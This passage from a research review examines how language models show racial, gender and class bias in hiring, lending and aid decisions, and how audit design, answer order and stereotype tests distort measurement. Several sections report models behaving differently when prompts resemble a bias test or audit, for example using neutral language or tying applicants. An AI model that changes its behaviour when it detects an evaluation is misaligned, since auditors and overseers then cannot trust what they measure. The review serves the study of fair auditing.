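| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
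| Race and quality (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

An auditor can't infer anything about racial preferences from the ties, because the instructions allowed equal ranks and a tie is the obvious answer for four identical applications. A model that would mark down Black applicants in ordinary use could just as easily give that answer. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race.

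Lukk, by contrast, had thought equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because the models almost never split money equally when the cause of need varied, even in transparent sets. But a cause of need, unlike a hobby, is arguably a reason to give someone more money, so Vohra and Ravikiran's comparison is fairer. Still, every set with identical applications also looked like a test, so their comparison can't show whether the models tied the applications because they were identical or because the set looked like a test.

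The multiple-choice question greatly overstated how often models recognised an audit, because one of its five options, "a test of fairness or demographic bias", suggested the answer. Models picked that option for 74% of the placebo sets, which compared no groups, but gave such an answer for only 5% when asked an open question. The audit's disguise seems to have worked, though the open question may have missed some recognition, because a model need not mention everything it could infer and the researchers scored the replies by keywords.

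A model can respond to signs of a test without any awareness of being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache, and measured which pronoun each model was likely to use. Prompts that mentioned gender or contained an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do, made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Small changes of this kind to two published bias tests shifted the results and sometimes reversed them. Gao and Kreiss think models may have learned that text resembling a bias test tends to contain neutral language.

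An "unknown" option can hide a model's preference, as a tie can. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the BBQ questions about stereotypes. It chose "unknown" for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but the probabilities it gave the other answers still leaned towards the stereotype. They cite another study in which removing the "unknown" option led to confident stereotyped answers.

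Forbidding ties between identical applicants doesn't solve the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a model forced to rank them has to answer arbitrarily, and that only the order in which the applicants appear consistently influences its answer.

### First on the list

The order in which applications are listed also matters when the applications differ. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in any of the three areas was 0.049. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so this doesn't establish that position matters more.

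Other studies also found that the order of options affects models' choices. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, also by Rozado, found that most models preferred the first person listed when the outcome was good. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favour the first of two candidates when both are strong, the second when both are weak, and the middle one when there are three. These effects were mostly stronger than those of gender. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping two answer options in BBQ changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

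If an auditor always lists the White applicant first, a model's preference for the first position will look like a preference for White applicants. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this error from the audit. Averaging doesn't help a real applicant, who appears in only one position. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the model could disadvantage a group whose surnames tend to come late, even if it has no preference between groups.

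### Weighing the two studies

Vohra and Ravikiran did not refute Lukk's results. They studied different decisions with fewer models, and they allowed ties where Lukk required a strict order. When they ran Lukk's aid requests on their five models, both effects were in the directions Lukk had reported, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

The two studies also focus on different groups. Lukk found a clear ranking penalty only for Asian claimants, and none for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's main test and their narrow bound on hiring rankings both compare Black with White applicants. For Asian applicants, their estimate of the change between rating and ranking was close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, easily wide enough to include a reversal like Lukk's. They ruled out a ranking penalty of that size only for Black names in hiring, in the models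 they tested.

The choice between rating and ranking résumés does not explain most of the conflict among earlier hiring audits. Gaebler's and Armstrong's teams both had GPT-3.5 assess résumés one at a time but reached opposite conclusions about race.

In Tan and colleagues' Singapore audit, much of the result held when the task changed. The models scored the résumés and also compared each one directly with a version that lacked the added details. The ethnic groups ranked in broadly the same order in both tasks. Men's advantage over women was less stable, since Malay and Indian women ranked above men of the same ethnic group in the direct comparisons.

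The evidence supports a modest version of Lukk's argument. Changing an audit's design can reverse a small bias, and name effects in recent models are often small enough for this to matter. But a given change will not necessarily reverse the result in a new setting.

### What a sound audit needs

The errors and gaps in these studies suggest some practical requirements.

- **The task the system will perform.** Nghiem and colleagues' list experiment would have missed the lower salaries for women. If an employer uses a model to rank people, an audit of its ratings is not enough.
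- **One change at a time.** Nghiem and colleagues changed both the question and the number of candidates, so they could not separate the two effects.
- **Applications that differ in quality.** Identical ones produced ties and equal splits, which say nothing about preferences. Each group also needs every application equally often.
- **A check on every subset of the data.** Vohra and Ravikiran broke the previous rule themselves when they tested new wordings of their instructions. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points under one wording, but by accident they had landed on weaker applications. Once the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.
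- **Every order of the candidates and answer options.** Otherwise a preference for a position can pass for a preference for a group.
- **A placebo.** Without one, nobody can say how much of the $121 gap in FairFund-Bench is noise.
- **A margin set in advance, and planted gaps near that size.** Vohra and Ravikiran's first 150 hiring sets found no significant penalty but were too few to exclude one, and their planted gaps were recovered reliably only when they were much larger than Lukk's.
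- **An open question about the purpose of the test.** The multiple-choice version found "fairness tests" in sets that compared no groups.

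## Whether tests of stereotyping predict decisions

An audit of decisions covers one task at a time and can take tens of thousands of prompts. A stereotype test takes less work, and if its score predicted a model's decisions, that one score could be used for hiring, lending and triage. But "predict" can mean three different things here.

- Models that stereotype more also make more unequal decisions. An employer choosing between products would need this to be true.
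- Within one model, the groups or names with the strongest associations get the worst decisions. This would tell an auditor which groups to check.
- Reducing a model's stereotypes makes its decisions more equal. Developers who train a model to do well on stereotype tests may be relying on this.

A test of stereotyping can predict which of two equally qualified applicants a model will score lower without predicting a large gap between their scores. Suppose a model lowers each applicant's score in exact proportion to how strongly it links their surname with poverty, but never by more than a hundredth of a point. The strength of that link perfectly predicts how much each score is lowered, yet applicants with the same qualifications get almost the same score.

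### Early tests on word embeddings

The first large comparison found that a common test of stereotyping was a poor predictor of unequal performance in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied WEAT, which measures whether the words for one group lie closer than the words for another to a set of attribute words, such as career terms, in a word embedding. The researchers compared the WEAT scores of hundreds of trained models with how unequally the models performed in applications, including working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. They found positive correlations only in "very restricted settings". Elsewhere the correlation was often negative or absent, and they advised researchers not to use such tests to measure a model's bias.

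Part of the problem was that the test and the application used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from the applications' own test sets. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even an embedding with a perfect WEAT score of 0 had an accuracy gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the pronoun task.

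*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also shows that the correlation depends on the dataset. Earlier work had found a strong correlation between a model's stereotyped associations and bias in its application when both were measured on the same dataset. When the associations were measured on a different dataset, r² fell to 0.025, so the associations accounted for 2.5% of the variation in that bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several association tests with bias in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Some tests tracked this bias closely, but *CrowS-Pairs* tracked it less closely.

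Stereotype tests don't agree well with each other either. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) scored older models on the gender questions in *StereoSet* and *CrowS-Pairs*. The scores from the two tests correlated at 0.325, which could be due to chance. The correlation rose to 0.667 after they repaired faulty questions and gave both tests a similar mix of stereotypes about personality, behaviour, beliefs and appearance. Before the repair, an employer looking for the least biased model could have picked a different one depending on which test they used.

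### Chilean surnames

None of those applications led to an actual job or loan. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared associations with simulated selection decisions in eight recent models. It used Chilean surnames because population records from Santiago show that some surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods.

In the association test, each model received a surname and divided 100 probability points among levels of university prestige, then did the same for types of secondary school. In the decision test, each model scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the same profile appeared with an elite surname, a common surname or no name. These and some additional tests produced 8,256 responses.

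The table gives the difference between elite and common surnames. The last column divides the difference in decision scores by the standard deviation, because some models' scores vary much more than others'.

| Model | High-status association (points) | Decision score (points) | Decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 |
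| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more points of high-status probability than common ones, but its decision scores for the two groups differed by only a hundredth of a point. All eight models also gave elite surnames more high-status probability than rare ones, so they weren't just reacting to unusual names. In five models, equivalence tests ruled out a decision effect as large as 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. The two small GPT models' results were too variable to rule out an effect of that size. Only Llama 4 Maverick significantly favoured elite surnames in its decisions, and it had the second-weakest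 association between elite surnames and high status.

Across the eight models, association and decision effect had a correlation of 0.201. To find how precise that figure is, a statistician can convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which is 0.204 here. With n models the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.447. The 95% interval for z is 0.204 ± 1.96 × 0.447, which runs from −0.67 to 1.08. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.79. Eight models are therefore too few to distinguish a strong positive relationship from a fairly strong negative one. Even the sign depends on the units. The figure of 0.201 comes from the decision scores in points, and the standardised effects in the last column give about −0.19.

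Abdullah X also matched elite and common surnames into ten pairs and compared each model's association with its decision for each pair. Across these 80 cases, the correlation was 0.065, and the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.16 to 0.28, which seems to exclude a strong relationship. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases come from only eight models and reuse the same names.

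The correlation was also likely to be low because most of these models had no detectable decision gap, and no test can predict which models discriminate more if none of them does. The study gives better evidence that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions. An auditor who saw only the 62.1 points would have badly overestimated the unfairness of Gemini's scores.

The models scored profiles without having to fill a limited number of places. Llama 4 Maverick's small effect, 0.095 standard deviations, could matter under a strict cut-off. If its scores followed a bell curve and an employer took the top 1%, common surnames would have an impact ratio of about 0.78. The study's margin of 0.10 is therefore too wide for very selective decisions, although the measured effects in the five models that passed were much smaller. The results also come from one run in one language.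 Abdullah X planned repeated runs and an English version but cancelled them when spending reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75.

### When decisions follow the association

More worryingly, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models' associations predicted the related decisions they were then asked to make. The paper is the journal version of the GPT-4 study described in the previous section. Its association test adapts a psychological test for people. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, reproduces part of a prompt in which the model has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list that includes "home", "wedding" and "management". The models tended to link women with the home and men with the office.

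These decisions were relative, such as which of two candidates should get which of two jobs. They had much the same form as the test, in which the model also divided a set of things between two people. A model that has just assigned "management" to Ben is already close to choosing him as the manager. The result is relevant to an employer who has a model compare candidates, but less relevant to one who has it score them separately, a task in which GPT-4 showed less bias.

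Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested one person at a time. They gave short texts in African American English or Standard American English to 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and never mentioned race. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as a tweet that began "I be so happy" and a counterpart that began "I am so happy". The researchers measured the probability that each model assigned to each adjective in a list as a description of the writer, and compared the two dialects.

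The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits, such as "brilliant", when asked about African Americans directly, but the traits they linked most strongly with the dialect were all negative.

The models' decisions were consistent with their associations with African American English. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1%. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English.

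A test of the models' stated views would have predicted the opposite of these decisions, while the dialect test correctly predicted their direction. But the main results don't show whether the models with the strongest associations also had the largest gaps in decisions. The models also had to decide whether to convict someone based on only a tweet, which no court would do, so the size of these gaps tells us little about how a model would decide with a case file.

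In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found some of the highest correlations. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. An occupation's bias score was the rate at which the model chose it when the pronoun was male, minus the rate when it was female. They calculated the scores twice, from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as the next words and from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in each of four models. On *BBQ* questions, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, but some were as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

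Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure and dataset for both sides of the comparison to avoid the mismatches in earlier studies. But this also made the two sides nearly the same question, so the correlation mostly shows that a model's answers are consistent across two formats, neither of which involves actual hiring.

The size of the bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.94, but the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. The same occupations leaned male or female, but less strongly.

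### Why the surname study came out differently

The age of the models is one possible explanation, since the surname study used models from 2025 and 2026. But dialect still affects the choice of job in at least one newer model. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 sentences in two dialects and made it choose whether the writer of each was a janitor or a software engineer. It chose janitor for 14 of the 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of the 15 in Standard American English.

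The study used so few sentences that this result shows only that the problem hasn't disappeared. The other two models had weaker gaps in job choice or none. One of them, Llama 3.2, called writers of African American English "stupid" ten times and writers of Standard American English five times, but these associations didn't carry over clearly into its choice of job.

Comparing two people at once may explain some of Bai et al.'s result, but it can't explain the dialect results, because Hofmann et al. and Ullasci et al. asked about one writer at a time, as the surname study did.

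The size of the gap could depend on the cue. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers train models to avoid open racism but include no examples that teach them to treat dialects equally. Developers probably don't include many examples about Chilean surnames and social class either, yet surnames barely affected decisions, so a lack of training examples is not enough to produce a gap. Dialect may have a stronger effect because it appears throughout a person's writing, whereas a surname is a single word.

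The studies also differ in how much other evidence the model had, which may best explain their different results. In the dialect experiments, the model's only information about the person was a sentence or two. In the surname study, the model had four kinds of evidence and, in the main test, explicit weights for scoring them. Sivakumar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B's bias in multiple-choice answers was 48.7% when the sentence left it unclear whom the pronoun meant, and 7.3% when the sentence made it clear.

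Good evidence about applicants doesn't always prevent bias, though. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore audit, the models ranked some ethnic groups above others even though the résumés listed full and identical qualifications. Abdullah X removed the scoring weights in one test but kept the evidence, and found no significant effect of elite surnames after correcting for the number of comparisons. Settling the question would require giving the same models both cues, with and without qualifications, for one applicant and for two, which none of these studies did.

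### Reducing the stereotype

Correlations can't show whether a stereotype causes an unequal decision. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, came closer to showing this by changing the stereotype and then looking at the decisions. They asked three small open models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They scaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1, and the difference between them is the stereotype gap. Llama 3.1 8B gave the stereotyped answers an average probability of 0.78 and the others 0.22, a gap of 0.56.

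The researchers then trained each model to minimise

L = −λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + λ₄L₄

where the λs are weights. The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. L₃ penalises any difference between the two probabilities, and L₄ penalises changes in how the model handles neutral text. Without L₃, training can overshoot. An ordinary unlearning method, which has no such term, made Gemma 2 give the anti-stereotyped answer with a probability of 1.00.

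The researchers then trained the original and altered models to predict from personal records whether someone had a job, earned more than $50,000 or was a good credit risk. The table gives the percentage-point gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, before and after the change.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
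| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The gap shrank in eight of the nine cases. With two other fairness measures included, 23 of 27 comparisons improved, but most of the improvements were small. Removing about nine tenths of Llama's stereotype gap reduced its 30.8-point gap in predicted income by half a point. On the credit data, Llama became less fair on two of the three measures.

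Most of the income gap probably comes from the records the models learned from, in which men earn more than women. A simple statistical model with no language model in it had a gap of 32.6 points on the same data. Changing what a language model associates with women can't remove that part of the gap, which likely explains the income result. The credit dataset is much smaller, so its larger changes may be partly noise.

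Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish a direct link between reducing the stereotype and improving fairness, or show that larger reductions produce larger gains. Phi-3, for example, had the smallest reduction in its stereotype gap but the largest fairness improvement on credit. They also didn't compare their models with ones given the same amount of extra training on unrelated text, so some of the improvement may have come from the retraining itself.

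Sivakumar and colleagues also tried to remove stereotypes, but none of their methods worked consistently across models and groups. In one, they added statements such as "most flutists are men" to the prompt to counter the usual associations. This cut the average bias in Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 9.3%. A stronger version, about "all" flutists, reversed the pattern of bias in three models but left it largely in place in Falcon 40B.

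Karvonen and Marks had more success with hiring decisions, and Cook and Kazinnik with lending decisions, by editing a model's internal activations. They changed how the model represented race or gender, but didn't measure whether any particular stereotype had weakened.

A developer can also improve a test score without affecting the associations that matter. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the traits that the models openly gave African Americans rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The traits they linked with African American English scored −1.15 and −1.03, and the difference between these two scores could be due to chance.

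### One model, very different scores

So far, this comparison has assumed that a model has a stable stereotype score. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models several tasks about the same groups and found large differences between tasks. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, an AI vendor. Their Stereotype Score is

number of stereotyped choices ÷ number of answered prompts

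so 0.5 means no overall preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on questions about which of two sentences was more plausible, and 0.910 on a task called "decision making".

The decision task doesn't test allocation the way a hiring or lending audit does, so the results don't establish that the model rejects stereotypes in conversation but applies them in decisions. In the sample prompt, two people from different named groups arrive at a community feast, only one may eat with the village elders, and the model has to choose in one word. The prompt gives only each person's group, so the model can avoid choosing between the groups only by not answering. A model that screens résumés can choose on merit.

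The score also leaves out refusals. If a model refuses 90 of 100 such prompts and picks the privileged group in the other 10, it scores 1.0, the same as a model that picks the privileged group every time. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1.000 on the decision task comes from 136 answers, compared with 1,026 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the plausibility score, the first sentence always described the marginalised group, so a model that tended to choose the second sentence would get a low score whatever it associated with the groups. Earlier audits found that models often favour one position, so some of the contrast between 0.156 and 0.910 may come from the order of the sentences.

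All seven models scored between 0.910 and 1.000 on the decision task, which leaves little variation for an association test to predict. On a test that asked models to assign people to high- and low-status roles, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.070 and Kimi-K2 scored 0.984, yet both scored 1.000 on the decision task. Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses stereotypes in answers to direct questions, while indirect questions still elicit them. Their own averages don't consistently support this, because four of the seven models scored higher on the direct tasks.

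### How the format changes the score

Even within one task, the layout of a question can change a fairness score. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on questions from *BBQ* and another fairness test in 22 formats. The formats kept the content of the questions the same but differed in how they labelled the answer options and in whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. The researchers ran each format five times.

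For each model and category of question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the format rather than from random differences between runs. On *BBQ*, the median share due to format was 54% for questions whose text gave the answer and 61% for the rest. On the other test, the medians for its two scores were 91% and 85%.

With 22 formats and five runs each, format would account for about 19% of the variation by chance alone. More importantly, these percentages describe variation within a single model. A share of 61% could be 61% of a very small amount, so it doesn't mean that format matters more than the choice of model.

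Other results show that the format can change scores enough to matter. For questions about sexual orientation whose text gave the answer, one model's *BBQ* score ranged from −0.145 to +0.005 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is fair. An auditor's choice of format would therefore have determined whether they reported a bias or almost none. In some categories, models moved from the top of the fairness ranking to the bottom.

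Unstable scores also make a real link between stereotypes and decisions harder to detect. In the standard formula from psychology, the correlation that researchers observe is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the differences between models that is real and not measurement error. Suppose the true correlation between stereotyping and unequal decisions is 0.8, but the reliabilities are 0.4 for the stereotype test and 0.5 for the decision audit. The observed correlation would be only about 0.36.

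A weak correlation like the one in the surname study could therefore understate the link between stereotyping and decisions. An employer would still have only the unreliable score to go by. Averaging over many formats would make the score more reliable, but it would also reduce the savings from using the test instead of auditing the decisions directly.

### From chat scores to agents

None of the studies in this section compares a model's stereotype score in chat with the outcomes it produces as an agent using tools over several steps. Tang and colleagues come closest to testing a longer process. They had two copies of a model discuss a question over several rounds and recorded when one adopted the other's answer. Some patterns held across three sets of questions, which suggests that conversation may give a steadier measure than single answers. But the copies had no tools, and their answers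 did not affect any applicant or patient.

Agents may also acquire biases that no test given before the task could have measured. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new social biases as they make a series of choices and learn from the results. A model could start such a task with no stereotype about a group and still end up treating its members unequally. To detect this, an auditor would have to follow the agent's choices throughout the task.

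## Biased summaries and recommendations passed to another reader

A stereotype score is hard to connect with a decision when the two come from separate questions. In some hiring systems the connection between text and decision is direct, because one model describes an applicant and a second model or a person uses that description to decide. A loan officer could likewise act on the invented credit problems in the mortgage audit. Systems in which several agents pass text to one another add more steps where one agent's text can affect another's decision.

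### Summaries with the same facts and a different verdict

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied how an applicant's name affects a summary of their résumé. They built 1,073 résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of job tasks and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models wrote 982,656 summaries.

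Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to report the applicant's experience using only the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how that experience suited the job. The models had to refer to every applicant as "they". No summary contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6% left out the first name. In those summaries, the name could influence a second reader only through its effect on the wording.

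A separate fact-checking model rated the first three sentences of each summary as well supported by the résumé, with only small differences between names. The average tone differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The fourth sentence varied more. For the same applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama 3.1 8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and of "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" when it was a Black man's. The first wording describes an ability, while the second sounds like a record of responsibility. A program that rates how far a text presents a person as in charge gave the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1. The researchers chose this pair because it was extreme, and most pairs differed far less.

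The models wrote each summary twice under the same name so that the effect of names could be separated from chance. A difference counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between these repeats. Changing the name produced large differences more often than repetition did in the three open models, but about as often as repetition did in GPT-4o-mini.

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10 after reading the original résumé, the summary's fourth sentence alone, or the whole summary. The table covers summaries written by Gemma, whose fourth sentences varied most. The flip rate is the share of the 28 possible pairs of names in which the applicant scored at least 6 under one name but not the other. If the applicant scored at least 6 under k of the eight names, the flip rate is k(8 − k)/28. When k is 4, for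 example, 16 of the 28 pairs differ, a flip rate of 57%.

| Model that scored | What it read | Scores differed by 2 or more points | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

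When the models read résumés, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, this difference disappeared or became negligible, but individual scores changed more often with the name. The more the sentences differed in how far they presented someone as in charge, the more the scores differed.

A comparison of average scores would miss the name's effect on individual applicants, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If one applicant scores 8 under name A and 5 under name B, and another scores 5 under name A and 8 under name B, both names average 6.5. With a cut-off of 6, one applicant passes under each name, but the name decided the outcome for both applicants.

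The practical effect depends on what the second reader sees. When the second reader saw the whole summary, the flip rate was slightly lower than with the résumé for GPT-4o-mini and slightly higher for Gemma. The facts in the first three sentences seem to have partly steadied the scores. In the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most, scores from the whole summary differed by at least two points 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the résumé.

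Chance also accounts for much of the instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence a lot, the sentence also changed a lot when the name stayed the same. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. Changing the name therefore mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. The flip rates in the table count every disagreement, whatever its cause.

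Nghiem and colleagues consider the instability harmful even though no group loses on average, because an applicant can miss out on a job for an arbitrary reason. That complaint is fair, but it differs from an allocative harm to a group. They suggest that employers generate each summary twice under the same name and have a person review those that differ greatly. This would catch about three quarters of the summaries most sensitive to a change of name, without the employer needing to know anyone's race or gender.

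### When models write the résumés too

Applicants also use language models, so a model may write the résumé that another model screens. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, tested both steps. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States. The researchers varied the applicant's gender and kept the other instructions the same. They then had models score the résumés and recommend salaries.

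The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier trained on the remaining text identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. The models had added these clues without being asked to, whereas in the Singapore audit researchers had planted the revealing hobbies and activities.

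*Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that women's and men's screening scores were close to equal on average but differed by occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by a similar amount where they hold more than 80%. In the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass a simulated first round of hiring.

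Averages hide unequal treatment here too, since a woman applying to be a mechanic doesn't benefit from the advantage another woman has in applying to be a nurse. In Nghiem and colleagues' study, the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from one résumé to the next, but here it follows the existing workforce, so an auditor can find it by checking each occupation separately.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies disagreed. They may explain some of the disagreement, since the studies covered different jobs, but they can't explain all of it, because Gao and colleagues found opposite gender gaps in different models given the same advertisements.

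The split by occupation was probably part of the project from early on. The public part of the project's registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), lists only overall gender differences in writing and screening as main outcomes. But a seminar abstract (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) already described larger effects in male-dominated occupations. It also reported that models discriminated against women and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. The near-zero average in 2026 is milder, perhaps because the models were newer.

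The researchers also studied résumé writing and résumé scoring separately. Models scored the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed, and the wording also affected scores. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model writes her résumé and when a model scores it.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, where an applicant's name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect on salary estimates, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap between men and women. The descriptive words accounted for the rest. The models also wrote a short recommendation for each applicant. They used more words about warmth and fewer about taking charge for women, largely because they repeated adjectives already in the résumé. Names alone seldom made a significant difference. A stereotype in the first document can therefore reappear in the recommendation that a recruiter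 reads, even if the model writing the recommendation adds little stereotyping of its own.

A model that receives few facts can invent more. In a study published in *Nature*, as Stanford University (2025) reports, ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote their résumés from the same initial information. It also gave older men higher ratings. The models in Nghiem and colleagues' study summarised complete work histories and changed few facts. The *PNAS* results fit this pattern, since detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in the résumés, although it did not remove the bias in screening.

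In the *PNAS* study, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré. The models recommended paying women 1.6% less on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with a large gender pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. When names replaced the explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 recommended more. The study did not follow real hiring, so nobody knows how often such differences keep someone from being hired.

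### People who choose with a biased recommender

Employers often respond to such findings by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether human review removes the bias. It cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without such review.

The researchers had 528 people in the United States screen applicants for 16 jobs, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

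The researchers set the recommendations in advance and made them look like the output of an AI system. Participants saw no recommendation, a neutral one (one white and one non-white candidate), a moderately biased one or a severely biased one. The moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates 61% to 84% of the time, depending on the job and the groups compared. These rates came from tests of real models. The severely biased ones favoured only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status ones. Some participants saw both biases reversed.

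Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they received no recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched them. When the bias was severe, participants favoured the recommended group up to 90% of the time.

If nobody chooses the unqualified candidate, three interview places for four qualified candidates give one group two interviews and the other one. If the favoured group got two interviews 90% of the time, its selection rate would be 95% and the other group's 55%. The impact ratio would be 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though a person made every choice.

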